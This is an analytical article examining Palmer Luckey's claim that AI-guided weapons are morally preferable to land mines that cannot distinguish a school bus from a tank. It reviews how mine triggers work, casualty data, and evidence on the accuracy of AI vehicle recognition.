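# Palmer Luckey's land mine argument for AI weapons

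## What did Luckey say, and when did he say it?

Palmer Luckey's land mine argument is a defense of artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons. Luckey, an American entrepreneur who co-founded the arms maker Anduril Industries in 2017, argues that it is not morally better to choose a weapon that cannot recognize its target over one that can. His usual example of a weapon that cannot recognize its target is a land mine. He has made the argument in several forms since at least October 2024, and the best-known version is from an April 2025 interview with the CBS television program *60 Minutes*.

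Sharyn Alfonsi, the correspondent, told Luckey that the idea of autonomous weapons scares some people. He agreed that it was "a scary idea", but said it was "a lot scarier" to imagine a weapon with no intelligence at all. He saw "no moral high ground to making a land mine" that cannot distinguish "a school bus full of children" from "Russian armor" (tanks and other armored vehicles). He said the choice is not "between smart weapons and no weapons" but "between smart weapons and dumb weapons". CBS News' *Anduril CEO unveils the Fury unmanned fighter jet*, the text accompanying a video of 18 May 2025, includes the whole exchange. The network's write-up of the broadcast, *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military*, repeats the remark and paraphrases the lines about fear.

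This ending turns Luckey's criticism of a bad kind of mine, which few people would dispute, into an answer to those who want no autonomous weapons at all. Both CBS articles mention the most prominent of them, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who has called lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant" and wants international law to ban them.

Luckey was 32 when CBS published the interview. He had founded the virtual reality company Oculus VR at 19 and sold it to Facebook in 2014 for $2 billion. Facebook later fired him. Luckey says it was because he gave $9,000 to a pro-Trump group, but Mark Zuckerberg has denied that politics was the reason. Anduril started in June 2017. By May 2026 it had more than 8,000 employees and a valuation of $31 billion, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Inside Anduril*. Brian Schimpf, an engineer, has been its chief executive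 since the beginning, although some press reports give Luckey the title. The business centers on Lattice, a software platform that merges data from satellites, drones, radar and cameras into one picture of a battlefield and coordinates machines on it. The company also builds surveillance towers, attack drones, missiles, interceptors that hunt other drones, submarines, soldiers' headsets and Fury, a fighter jet without a cockpit. Neither CBS nor Garfinkle lists a land mine among the products. Luckey's remark uses the mine as an example of older weapons and compares it with the kind Anduril sells.

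### Mines, autonomy and the human in the loop

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, unlike a remotely controlled weapon, which an operator steers from a distance. Luckey gave CBS News the example of Anduril's large submarine, the Dive XL. He said he could send it away for months with orders to listen for particular signatures, and to run from one, hide from another and follow a third. It would do all this on its own computer, without communicating.

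Military writers describe a person's role in such systems by its place in a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack without approval, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or can stop it. Luckey says that every Anduril weapon has a "kill switch" that lets an operator intervene. A kill switch by itself only puts a human on the loop. It also needs a working link between the operator and the weapon, which a submarine on a silent mission would not have.

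The two main kinds of land mine are anti-personnel mines, which explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person, and anti-vehicle mines, which are designed for a vehicle to set off. Luckey never says which kind he means, but his example of a bus and a tank concerns anti-vehicle mines, which the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 does not cover. Either kind comes close to the definition of an autonomous weapon, since nobody acts between the laying of the mine and the explosion. It is more doubtful that a mine "selects" anything, since it responds to a trigger.

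### The versions in order

Luckey has used the phrase "no moral high ground", or a close variant, on at least five occasions, though not always about the same thing.

| Date | Setting | What has no moral high ground |
|---|---|---|
| Probably 2022 | Public talk in Sydney | Refusing to work on autonomous weapons |
| 1 October 2024 | Pepperdine University | A land mine that cannot tell a school bus from a Russian tank |
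| 8 April 2025 | Question session at TED | Refusing AI that would let mines tell the two apart; relying on remote control that an enemy can jam |
| April 2025, published 18 May | *60 Minutes* | Making a land mine that cannot tell a school bus from Russian armor |
| 7 December 2025 | *Fox News Sunday* | Using "inferior technology" |

The Sydney talk was a recruiting event for Anduril's Australian arm. Scott-Stevenson, in *Virtual reality, autonomous weapons and the future of war*, reports that the first question from the audience was about the risks of autonomous AI. Luckey replied that there was no moral high ground in staying out of the field, because "less principled people" would then do the work. This argument is about rivals and doesn't depend on AI making weapons more discriminating. Scott-Stevenson's account of the talk doesn't mention land mines. Luckey also promised that Anduril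 would always keep a "human in the loop", which he explained as a person "directly responsible" for any life or death decision. That is a looser requirement than having a person approve each attack, since a commander can be responsible for a weapon that chooses its targets after launch. Scott-Stevenson doubted that the promise fitted the rest of the talk, in which Luckey had imagined wars with billions of robots, too many for people to pilot one by one.

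Luckey was using the land mine argument by 1 October 2024 at the latest. That day he spoke with Jim Gash, the president of Pepperdine University in California, before an audience of 400 and on a livestream, according to Pepperdine University's *Palmer Luckey Receives President's Award for Excellence in Freedom* (2024). The university's account omits the land mine, but Gizmodo's *'I'm a Propagandist'* quotes him asking "where's the moral high ground in a landmine" that cannot distinguish a bus "full of kids" from "a Russian tank".

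Luckey was replying to the slogan that a robot should never decide who lives and who dies. In a passage that Slashdot reproduces from the news site TechCrunch, he said America's adversaries use phrases like this one that "sound really good in a sound bite". Gizmodo reports that he went further and described "a shadow campaign" at the United Nations to talk Western countries out of military AI. In Gizmodo's account, he also argued that an army without weapons that can get past Russian or Chinese jamming and strike precisely has to use larger bombs and do more collateral damage, a second example alongside the land mine.

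TechCrunch contrasted Luckey's remarks with a statement made five days before by Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of the military drone company Shield AI. Tseng had said that weapons would never be fully autonomous, with an algorithm making the final decision to kill, because "no one wants that". When TechCrunch asked Anduril for comment, a spokesperson, Shannon Prior, qualified Luckey's words. The Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune summarized the reply as saying that Luckey had not suggested that robots should decide independently to kill. This is consistent with what he said at Pepperdine, where he attacked the slogan without endorsing its opposite, but it leaves open what he would permit.

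At the same event, Gash heard that someone had recently asked Luckey, a former journalism student, whether he still thought like a journalist. Luckey answered that he is "a propagandist" who will "twist the truth" to get people to believe what he needs them to. This is a fair reason to check his mine comparison, though it isn't evidence that the comparison is wrong.

The TED session followed on 8 April 2025. After Luckey's talk on deterring a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the technologist Bilawal Sidhu asked what he thought of people who oppose building "killer robots" at all. According to the transcript of Luckey's *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III* (2025), he answered that he loves killer robots, and that for thousands of years people have built tools that separate the design of a weapon from the moment of violence, such as pit traps, spike traps and anti-ship mines. He called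 ruling out a technology that might give better results "an abdication of responsibility". He then imagined an opponent saying "I refuse to use AI because I don't want mines" that can tell a school bus full of children from Russian armor, and said such a person has no moral high ground.

He proposed instead to judge weapons "problem by problem", asking whether each is ethical and whether people are "taking responsibility for this use of force". He rejected remote control as a compromise, arguing that large wars will have too many machines for each to have its own operator, and that an enemy can disable the weapon by breaking the radio link. He added that autonomous weapons have long existed. By his account, missiles that seek out enemy radar date from before the Vietnam era, and American destroyers can already fire on targets without a human decision.

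CBS recorded its interview in the same month but gives no day, so it is unclear which of the two April versions came first. Both mention the bus and "Russian armor", whereas at Pepperdine Luckey had spoken of a tank. He also repeats other lines alongside the land mine argument. In Sydney he feared "very evil people using very basic AI", at Pepperdine it was "dumb AI being used by evil people", and on *60 Minutes* "evil people with mediocre advances in technology". These are practiced answers, so the small differences between them are more interesting than they would be if he were improvising.

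On *Fox News Sunday* on 7 December 2025, Luckey told the host, Shannon Bream, that decisions about life and death are "too morally fraught" for anything but the best technology available, "AI or quantum, or anything else", according to Business Insider's report, *Anduril's Palmer Luckey makes an ethical case for using AI in war* (2025). He said anyone who kills people in war must minimize collateral damage and be as certain as possible. He therefore saw "no moral high ground in using inferior technology", even for those who could then say "We never let a robot decide who lives and who dies". The reported remarks do not mention land mines. Thubron's headline, *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives*, is blunter than the quotation. Still, the Fox remarks are harder to reconcile with Prior's clarification than the Pepperdine ones, because Luckey now said outright that keeping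 robots out of such decisions has no moral merit if the result is a worse weapon.

### TechRadar's reprint

TechRadar repeated the remark on 5 August 2026 in *Quote of the day by Anduril founder Palmer Lucky*, which misspells his name in the headline. The article dates the words to April 2025 but mistakenly places them in the question session of a TED talk. The quotation it prints matches the CBS text word for word, beginning with the "scary idea", moving on to a weapon without "any level of intelligence", and ending with the making of a single land mine.

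Luckey used none of those phrases at TED, where he spoke of mines in the plural and of someone who refuses to use AI. The edited transcript, the automatic captions of *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III* and Defence Connect's trade press report, *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey*, match on these points. The two occasions were probably confused because they fell in the same month and Luckey mentioned the bus and the armor at both.

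TechRadar also omits the next two sentences, on the choice between smart and dumb weapons, although its article has the subheading "Dumb vs smart weapons". Readers of the reprint therefore see the land mine example but not the alternative that Luckey was ruling out. The same series had carried the Fox quotation in June 2026. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by Anduril CEO Palmer Luckey*, credited that quotation to the right program but mistakenly called Luckey Anduril's CEO, a position held by Schimpf.

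### What changes, and what the remark claims

At Pepperdine and on *60 Minutes*, Luckey criticizes a weapon that is easy to criticize, while at TED he criticizes people who oppose autonomous weapons. Taken literally, the TED sentence says these people want mines that cannot recognize a school bus. They do not, so Luckey must mean that such mines are a consequence of their refusal. By the Fox interview, he has replaced the example with a general rule. His use of the word "inferior" there assumes that the weapon with AI is better, which is the point most in dispute. The Fox version does have one advantage over the others, because it gives a standard, less collateral damage and more certainty, by which somebody could test the rule.

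The *60 Minutes* version is the fullest one that mentions land mines, and it contains four claims that need different kinds of evidence. The claim about mines is that they will explode under a bus as readily as under a tank. Whether that is true depends on their triggers and sensors, and may vary by type of mine. The claim about AI, which Luckey does not state but his comparison depends on, is that software inside a weapon can tell the bus from the tank in mud, smoke and bad light often enough to make the people on the bus safer.

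Luckey's contrast between smart and dumb weapons implies that armies will field one or the other. It leaves out fielding neither, or fielding a weapon that needs a person to approve each attack. His moral claim is that refusing AI deserves no ethical credit when the refusal leaves a more indiscriminate weapon in use. A person can agree that mines can't distinguish between targets but doubt that software does so well enough to replace them. Someone else can accept both of Luckey's points and still prefer that armies use neither weapon.

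## What can a land mine tell apart today?

Luckey's claim about mines is right for the common kind. An ordinary anti-vehicle mine responds to weight, and a school bus is far heavier than needed to set one off. Other mines respond to metal, sound or vibration, and some newer ones combine several sensors to pick out heavy or armored vehicles. It is less clear how those would respond to a passing bus, partly because many of the public descriptions come from their manufacturers and the armies that buy them.

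### What sets off an anti-vehicle mine

A mine detects a tank indirectly, by responding to a physical effect the tank has on its surroundings. Designers choose an effect that a person on foot will rarely produce. The Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD, 2002) lists five: pressure on the ground, a disturbance of the magnetic field, sound, vibration in the soil, and heat. Other mines respond to contact, when a vehicle pushes over a rod or scrapes against a wire.

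The simplest anti-vehicle mines are set off by pressure. They generally need more than 100 kilograms, compared with about 5 kilograms for a pressure-activated anti-personnel mine, according to *What is a landmine*, an explainer from the Swiss mine clearance organization FSD. The threshold varies by model. Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* (2002), a survey of mines then held by members of the Mine Ban Treaty, lists 60 to 140 kilograms for one Brazilian mine and 300 kilograms for an Argentine one.

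A heavy bus would set off a common pressure mine if a wheel passed over it. A full-size school bus weighs several tonnes even when empty, which puts roughly a tonne or more on each wheel. Most cars would set it off too, since a 1.5-tonne car puts about 375 kilograms on each wheel. A higher threshold might spare cars, but it would not separate buses from military vehicles, because a loaded bus can weigh as much as a light armored vehicle.

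The threshold is meant to spare people on foot, but it doesn't always do so. Experts at a seminar of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended a minimum of 150 kilograms, or a design that needs pressure over a wide area. But in May 2001 the campaign group Landmine Action presented research, done with Loughborough University, showing that people who run, skip or climb down from a truck can exert a force far greater than the equivalent of 150 kilograms.

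Contact triggers have a similar weakness. A tilt rod is an upright rod that fires the mine when something pushes it over. A person can push hard enough to set it off, and several countries have destroyed theirs for this reason. The "scratch wire" on the AT2 mine is more selective. This short, flexible probe scrapes along the underside of a passing vehicle, and the mine's electronics check the resulting vibration before it fires. That should exclude many accidental touches, but nothing in the description suggests that it would keep the mine from firing under a bus.

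Magnetic mines respond to metal objects or to a change in the surrounding magnetic field. People on foot carry little metal, but the ICRC's experts thought small amounts could in theory still set off such a mine. They suggested adding a second sensor "to assure target discrimination", but didn't recommend any thresholds. Human Rights Watch reports that Italy and Germany, which both owned the air-dropped MIFF magnetic mine, apparently disagreed about how to classify it. Italy decided it was an anti-personnel mine and planned to destroy its stock, while Germany decided it was not. If experts can disagree about whether a mine will react to a person, there is little reason to trust it not to react to a bus, which contains tonnes of steel.

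Sound and vibration carry more information. Tracks and wheels shake the ground differently, and a large engine sounds different from a small one, so a sensor can in principle tell a tracked vehicle from a wheeled one, or a heavy vehicle from a light one. It is harder to separate vehicles that are alike in these respects, such as a bus and an army truck, which both have large diesel engines and rubber tires. Many armored vehicles also run on wheels. The experts could not name an anti-vehicle mine that relied on sound or vibration alone. Heat is even less useful for telling vehicles apart, since every running engine is warm. The experts advised against using infrared sensors as the only trigger because these can act like a tripwire.

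Nearly all of this discussion was about people on foot. Campaigners argued that the Mine Ban Treaty covers any mine that a person can set off by accident, so governments had to ask whether it covered their anti-vehicle mines. France's defense ministry looked for a better trigger for one of its mines, one that could discriminate "between vehicles and people". Telling a civilian vehicle from a military one is harder, and weight and metal help little.

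### Mines that respond to a vehicle's signature

Designers have been trying for decades to make mines more discriminating. By 2002, GICHD was describing side-attack mines with a "sophisticated sensor package", usually based on light anti-tank rockets and effective to about 100 meters. It also mentioned the American Hornet, a top-attack weapon then in production, which covers an area and doesn't need a vehicle to drive over it. So even then, the mine without "any level of intelligence" that Luckey described on *60 Minutes* was not the only kind available.

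The current American example is the XM204, made by Textron Systems. According to Janes, a defense publisher, the module weighs about 36 kilograms, holds four munitions and is placed by hand. Another Janes article lists its sensors as a radar on a telescopic mast, a seismic sensor and an acoustic sensor. When triggered, it fires an armor-piercing munition at the top of a vehicle, where the armor is thinner. Textron's brochure, *XM204*, gives a strike radius of 50 meters.

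Descriptions of the weapon differ on which vehicles it can distinguish, and the difference matters for the bus. Textron Systems' *Terrain Shaping* advertises "discriminatory targeting sensors" that will engage armored vehicles, including tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and the machines that army engineers use to breach obstacles. Janes, citing an official, reports that the microphones detect approaching "heavy" wheeled and tracked vehicles, a category that includes buses. The two accounts are compatible if the radar and the other sensors later exclude heavy but unarmored vehicles. Armor makes no sound of its own, so the microphones could detect it only indirectly, from the sound of the engine and the running gear.

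Without an error rate, the maker's word "discriminatory" is only a sales claim. The useful test would be to drive buses, delivery trucks and ambulances past the weapon and count how often it fires. The Army has tested the XM204 at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. According to *Army’s XM204 terrain-shaping munition set for fielding in Europe* (Chambers and Dawoud, 2025), it passed first article testing, which validated its performance and reliability. Such tests check that early production units meet the specification, so they show how the weapon responds to civilian vehicles only if the specification covers them.

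The XM204 is no longer experimental. In July 2022, Textron won a $354 million contract for the first production run. Soldiers have since trained with the weapon at Grafenwoehr in Germany, and it has reached initial operational capability, meaning a first unit can use it, according to the U.S. Army's *XM204 terrain-shaping munition achieves Urgent Materiel Release*.

The three sensors broadly follow the ICRC experts' advice not to rely on a single signal. But more sensitive sensors, which can help a mine distinguish between vehicles, may also make it more dangerous to the people who clear it. Human Rights Watch noted in 2002 that people had raised questions about whether one magnetic mine, the FFV-028, could explode when a mine detector swept over it.

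### The Army's mine-laying test

In May 2026 the US Army tested the Autonomous Volcano at Camp Grayling in Michigan. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) describes a driverless truck carrying the Volcano, a dispenser that has been in service for decades and can scatter up to 960 mines over about 32 acres. Soldiers first fired it by remote control, using inert canisters. The system then laid two minefields at the same time without human help.

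The Autonomous Volcano automates the laying of mines. The project put an old dispenser on a new truck to keep engineers out of danger, and the changes Sampson reports are all to the vehicle and its software. Human Rights Watch classed the Volcano's anti-vehicle mine as magnetic in 2002, in a discussion of the version Britain had bought. A mine of that kind would respond to the same signals whether a soldier or a computer had driven the truck. Luckey's school bus would be no safer on a road mined by the Autonomous Volcano, and the road might be easier to mine because no crew would have to risk going there.

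The system automatically logs where it has laid mines and uploads the locations to the Army's shared battlefield map. This could help civilians, because clearance teams work faster with accurate records, provided that the army keeps them and hands them over. Logging positions is a much simpler computing task than recognizing a bus, and it doesn't depend on the mine.

### Self-deactivation, operator control and recognition

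People call a mine "smart" if it switches itself off, needs an operator to fire it, or recognizes its target. These features protect different people, and a mine can have one without the others.

Self-deactivation protects people who arrive after the fighting has moved on. The XM204 has a self-destruct switch with several time settings, which the U.S. Army says is meant to keep the weapon from remaining dangerous for years or decades after a conflict. Textron says it also protects the army's own follow-on forces. The timer doesn't protect a bus that drives by before it runs out, and if the mechanism fails, somebody still has to find and destroy the explosive.

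With an operator-fired munition, a person decides whether each explosion happens. In the US Army's Spider system, sensors alert a soldier at a control station that somebody is approaching, and the soldier chooses whether to fire. Human control reduces the risk of misidentification, as long as the operator can see what is there and has time to look. It also reduces the danger after a war, since nobody remains at the controls. The Mine Ban Treaty does not prohibit such remote-controlled mines, as Counter-IED Report's *Backgrounder on Anti-Vehicle Landmines* explains. However, they need a working link to the operator, a weakness Luckey raised at TED.

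Remote arming is a looser form of control. The Army plans to network the XM204 and a version of the Volcano so that soldiers can arm and disarm whole fields from a distance. A commander could then open a road for refugees and close it afterwards, which would be an improvement over a mine that stays live until it explodes or expires. But once the field is armed, the sensors determine which vehicle sets off a mine, and nobody approves the individual attack.

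Luckey's argument is about improving target recognition, which protects civilians who arrive while the mine is live. The XM204 already attempts a crude version by sorting vehicles by sound, vibration and radar return. Whether AI can do this well enough is a separate question. Even a mine with good target recognition would need a limit on how long it stays armed, because every passing vehicle is another chance to make a mistake.

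As a made-up example, suppose 20 civilian vehicles a day pass within reach of a mine whose sensors mistake one in 500 for a target. The mine has about an 8 percent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle over two days, and is almost certain to attack one over a year. A timer that disables the mine after two days would therefore protect civilians more than a large improvement in recognition would. On a busy road in the first hours of a battle, better recognition would help more, because even a short timer would not yet have run out.

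The danger that a mine will outlast its war is therefore a different problem from the danger that it will misidentify a target. A mine could identify targets very accurately on the day it is laid and still be a hazard 40 years later, when its battery is dead, its sensors have corroded and its explosive is intact. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* records that clearance teams found and destroyed two anti-vehicle mines in the Falkland Islands in August and December 2024. The war there ended in 1982, and Britain had reported in 2020 that clearance was complete. Mines can also move after they are laid. South Korea's military said in July 2024 that monsoon rain had swept away some North Korean anti-personnel mines, so a map of the original minefield would no longer show where those mines are.

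### Who mines hurt

The 2026 edition of the *Landmine Monitor*, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' annual casualty count, lists at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025, the highest total since 2020. That is 10 percent more than in 2024, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the clearance charity Mines Advisory Group. *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a report in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, gives 1,955 killed and 4,930 injured, which leaves 44 people in neither group.

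Civilians made up 84 percent of the casualties whose status was known. Children made up half of the civilian casualties whose age was known, according to Teknisk Ukeblad, but news reports often say they were half of the casualties. The difference matters because the age group was unknown for 2,208 of the 6,279 casualties in the 2024 data, more than a third.

Myanmar had the most casualties in 2025, with 1,891, followed by Syria with 1,602. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the global total to new use, production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines. That explanation fits Myanmar, where the army and its opponents are both laying mines, better than it fits Syria. Casualties in Syria rose by more than 50 percent after the Assad government fell, when large numbers of civilians went home. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, a co-author of the *Landmine Monitor*, called it "a post-war crisis",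 according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), a reprint of an Associated Press story. Mines that were better at recognizing targets during the fighting would have helped these people only if that ability had still worked after the war.

The most recent breakdown of casualties by type of device is for 2024, from ICBL-CMC and Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), which summarizes the same edition of the Monitor. The breakdown has no separate total for anti-vehicle mines, but subtracting the other categories from the overall total leaves 918 casualties for anti-vehicle mines and mines of unspecified type together.

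| Device, 2024 | All casualties | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Improvised mines | 2,077 | 283 |
| Manufactured anti-personnel mines | 1,540 | 238 |
| Explosive remnants other than cluster munitions | 1,431 | 945 |
| Anti-vehicle mines and mines of unspecified type | 918 | 150 |
| Undifferentiated mines and remnants | 255 | 63 |
| Cluster munition remnants | 58 | 22 |
| Total | 6,279 | 1,701 |

Of the 150 children in the fourth row, only eight are known to have been casualties of anti-vehicle mines. According to the records, then, children are rarely hurt in the way Luckey describes, when a school bus hits a mine meant for tanks. More than half of the children were casualties of explosive remnants, such as unexploded shells and grenades, which children often pick up out of curiosity or mistake for toys. Better sensors in anti-vehicle mines would not prevent these casualties.

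Eight is a minimum. The other 142 children were casualties of mines of unspecified type, some of which may have been anti-vehicle. Improvised mines are also hard to classify. ICBL-CMC believes that most of them would go off under a person as well as a vehicle, but after an explosion it is usually impossible to tell how sensitive the trigger was. Many casualties also go unrecorded, especially in countries at war.

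The bus in Luckey's remark is hypothetical, but ICBL-CMC describes real attacks on smaller civilian vehicles in the Sahel. In Burkina Faso, a woman and a child died when their bicycle hit an explosive device in May 2024, and a three-wheeler hit another in June 2025, killing one person and injuring two. In Togo, a device killed all five members of a refugee family traveling in a donkey cart. Reports blame the jihadist group JNIM for all three attacks, although ICBL-CMC cautions that it is difficult to confirm whether victims set off the devices used in the region. If they did, the attacks support Luckey's description of a weapon that cannot tell targets apart, since a bus would also set off a trigger that responds to a bicycle. But an armed group that makes its own bombs is unlikely to buy the sensors that Anduril or Textron could offer.

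Anti-vehicle mines also do harm that casualty figures do not include. A single suspected mine can close a road to farmers, aid convoys and returning families, even if it never explodes. GICHD's *Humanitarian Impact from MOTAPM* (the diplomatic abbreviation for "mines other than anti-personnel mines") found that these mines raise the cost of aid projects, so the same money helps fewer people. A mine that could reliably recognize a bus would reduce this harm only if the driver knew what kind of mine it was and trusted it enough to drive past.

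## Could AI tell a school bus from a tank?

In good light and at close range, current software can usually tell a bus from a tank, since the two differ in shape, size, heat and sound. A pressure plate can't, so Luckey's comparison has a real basis. But it is uncertain how often the software would be wrong on an actual road. In recent tests, accuracy fell by more than half when the terrain or the distance differed from the training data. Where buses are common and tanks are rare, even a 1 percent error rate would make the weapon more likely to hit a civilian vehicle than a tank.

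### From the sensor to the shot

Target recognition starts with a sensor, which turns part of a scene into data. Some mines already use sound, vibration and radar, and a recognition system could add an ordinary or thermal camera. No later step can restore what the sensor failed to record. If a hedge hides all of a bus except the roof, the software has to identify the bus from its roof alone.

The software then searches the data for anything that stands out from the road, trees and buildings. This step, detection, usually produces a box around part of an image. The next step, classification, assigns the contents of the box to a class such as tank, truck or bus. Most current systems do this with a neural network, a program that learns from large numbers of labeled examples. Nobody gives it a rule such as "tanks have guns", so it may rely on anything that separates the classes in its examples,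 including the ground under the vehicles. A basic classifier also has no label for "none of these", so it would give a combine harvester whichever known label fits best.

Each label comes with a confidence score, usually a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 for "tank" means a 90 percent chance that the object is a tank only if about nine in ten objects with that score really are tanks. Engineers can check this on test images, but the result may not hold on a road that looks different from those images.

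Finally, the weapon compares the score with a firing threshold. With a human in the loop, a score above the threshold would only alert a person, who could look again. An autonomous mine would explode without that second look, and someone has to choose its threshold before it goes into the ground.

Lowering the threshold makes the mine attack more tanks, including muddy or half-hidden ones with middling scores, but also more buses. Raising it spares buses but misses more tanks, and only better sensors or software can reduce both errors. An army buying mines to stop tanks would choose a lower threshold than a family on a bus would. A single accuracy figure is therefore little help in judging a weapon. The useful figures are the detection rate and the false alarm rate at the threshold the weapon will actually use.

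### One tank among a thousand civilian vehicles

Even if a weapon has a low false alarm rate, most of its victims can be civilians when the base rate (the share of traffic made up of real targets) is low.

Call the false alarm rate f, and call the detection rate d, which is the share of tanks that the software correctly classes as targets. Suppose that C civilian vehicles use a road for every T tanks, in random order, and that the mine has one shot and stays armed until it fires. For every C + T vehicles, the software produces on average fC false alarms and dT correct detections. Whichever comes first uses up the mine, so the chance that its one shot hits a civilian vehicle is

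P = fC / (fC + dT)

Now suppose 1,000 civilian vehicles pass for each tank, and the software detects 99 percent of tanks. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, it produces 10 false alarms for every 0.99 correct detections. The chance that a given victim is civilian is 10 divided by 10.99, or about 91 percent.

| False alarm rate | Chance that the one shot hits a civilian vehicle |
|---|---|
| 100% (the mine fires at any vehicle) | 99.9% |
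| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 9% |
| 0.001% | 1% |

Recognition helps. On this road, a mine that fires at anything almost always hits a civilian, while a mine with a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent hits a civilian about one time in eleven when it fires. Even at a rate of 1 percent, about 90 vehicles pass on average before the mine fires, so a timer might run out first.

But the mine in the second row classifies 99 percent of tanks and 99 percent of civilian vehicles correctly. Its maker could truthfully advertise it as 99 percent accurate, even though nine in ten of the vehicles it hit would be civilian. To reduce that share to one in a hundred, the software could mistake only one in 100,000 civilian vehicles for a tank.

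The traffic matters as much as the software. If the authorities closed the road to most civilians, so that only 10 civilian vehicles passed for each tank, the mine with a 1 percent false alarm rate would have about a 9 percent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. Making the software a hundred times less prone to false alarms would reduce the risk by the same amount. War can also increase civilian traffic, as when an evacuation puts many buses on the road at once.

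A higher threshold would also protect civilians, but the mine would miss more tanks. If a stricter setting cut false alarms from 1 percent to 0.01 percent but made the mine ignore half of all tanks, the chance that a given victim was a civilian would fall from 91 to about 17 percent. An army might not accept a mine that misses so many tanks.

The formula treats f as an average over all civilian vehicles, but real errors tend to cluster. Software that mistakes one model of bus for a target will probably do so again the next time one passes. A fleet of such buses on a daily school run would face a much higher risk than the average suggests.

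On *Palmer Luckey on the Next Generation of Intelligence* (2026), an episode of the International Spy Museum's podcast SpyCast, Luckey imagined a soldier's helmet that tracks the enemy with 99 percent accuracy. He accepted that a soldier who depended on it might overlook the remaining 1 percent, and called this a problem of training and discipline. The same error rate is more alarming in an autonomous mine, because there is no soldier whose training could make up for its errors.

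### What recent tests measured

Older image recognition software could fail to recognize a school bus, Luckey's own example. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used computer graphics to turn familiar objects, including a school bus, into unusual positions. Networks that easily recognized the objects in a normal position misclassified them in 97 percent of possible positions. Most of those positions never occur in ordinary traffic, so the figure exaggerates the danger on a road. It does show that the networks had learned to recognize typical views of a bus but not others.

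Newer models are much better at naming vehicles. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch research organization TNO, tested several models on photographs of 18 kinds of military vehicle, five of them tanks. The models match images with text, so they need only the vehicles' names and no special training. OpenAI's original CLIP models got 31 to 35 percent right, and the largest recent model got 88.5 percent.

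This test was harder than Luckey's task in one way, because it required telling apart similar tanks such as the T-72 and T-90, which a weapon would not need to do to spare a bus. It was easier in other ways, because the photographs came from public sources and most were sharp, with the vehicle in the center. None of the 18 classes was civilian, so the test did not measure how often a model would mistake a bus for a military vehicle. Van Woerden and colleagues also did not test vehicles in unusual positions, so it is unclear how far the newer models have overcome the weakness that Alcorn and colleagues found.

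Footage from a real war gave more uneven results. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested one of the same models, which had scored 81 percent on the photographs, on 289 images of military vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. It classified 81 percent correctly in one video, 88 percent in another and only 45 percent in the third. They attribute the spread to video quality. Average accuracy is a poor measure for a weapon, because the danger to people nearby depends on how accurate it is in the conditions there.

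Software has to find a vehicle before it can classify it, and this step can fail as well. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested widely used detectors trained only on public, mostly civilian images. TNO worked on the test with Rheinmetall, Hensoldt, Kongsberg and other partners, using 80 new videos from France and Norway, some with snow, rain or trees in the way. All vehicles formed one class and people another, so the detectors did not have to tell tanks from cars. The best detector still scored only 29.3 percent in average precision, a measure that accounts for both missed objects and false detections.

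Part of the loss came from boxes that left out a tank's gun barrel, which hardly matters in practice, so that figure doesn't mean the software missed seven vehicles in ten. Scores were also much higher for large objects than for small ones. The comparison is mainly a warning against using off-the-shelf civilian software, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial.

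Such training works very well as long as conditions stay the same. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on thermal images of a T-72 tank, another armored vehicle, an SUV and a pickup truck at distances of 1 to 2.5 kilometers. On new images from the same distances, it scored 99.6 percent in average precision. At 3 kilometers, it scored 37.7 percent, with its lowest score on the pickup (16.3 percent) and its highest on the tank (62.2 percent). Safdar and colleagues suggest that the tank's size and stronger heat signature explain the difference.

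This test comes closest to Luckey's question, because it mixes military and civilian vehicles. At 3 kilometers, about 30 percent of the objects that the software labeled as a T-72 tank were something else. The test used equal numbers of images of each vehicle. If all the wrong labels were applied to the other three vehicles, the software mistook roughly 9 percent of their images for a tank, compared with about 0.1 percent at the familiar distances. At these rates, the victim in the road example would be a civilian more than 99 percent of the time at the unfamiliar distance and a little over half the time at the familiar ones. This conversion is rough, since the software may have applied some false labels to empty desert or the other armored vehicle, but it suggests that the benefit of recognition can quickly disappear at unfamiliar distances.

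A change of scenery is a problem for a mine, but a change in range from 2.5 to 3 kilometers is not, because a mine fires at tens of meters. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) studied radar images of 40 civilian vehicle models, including buses, vans and trucks. A network trained on two plain landscapes correctly named 96.8 percent of the vehicles in those landscapes, but 22.8 percent in a factory area, a city and a woodland that it had not been trained on. Other networks had scored between 12.9 and 33.6 percent on the same test.

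Shaya then looked for the cause by blacking out parts of the images. When training and test images came from the same places, a network given only the background still identified 63.3 percent of the vehicles, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing. The network had partly learned the ground around each vehicle, which was useless or harmful in other places. Removing the background in the unfamiliar landscapes raised accuracy from 22.8 to 30.8 percent. A larger model, trained beforehand on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background even more.

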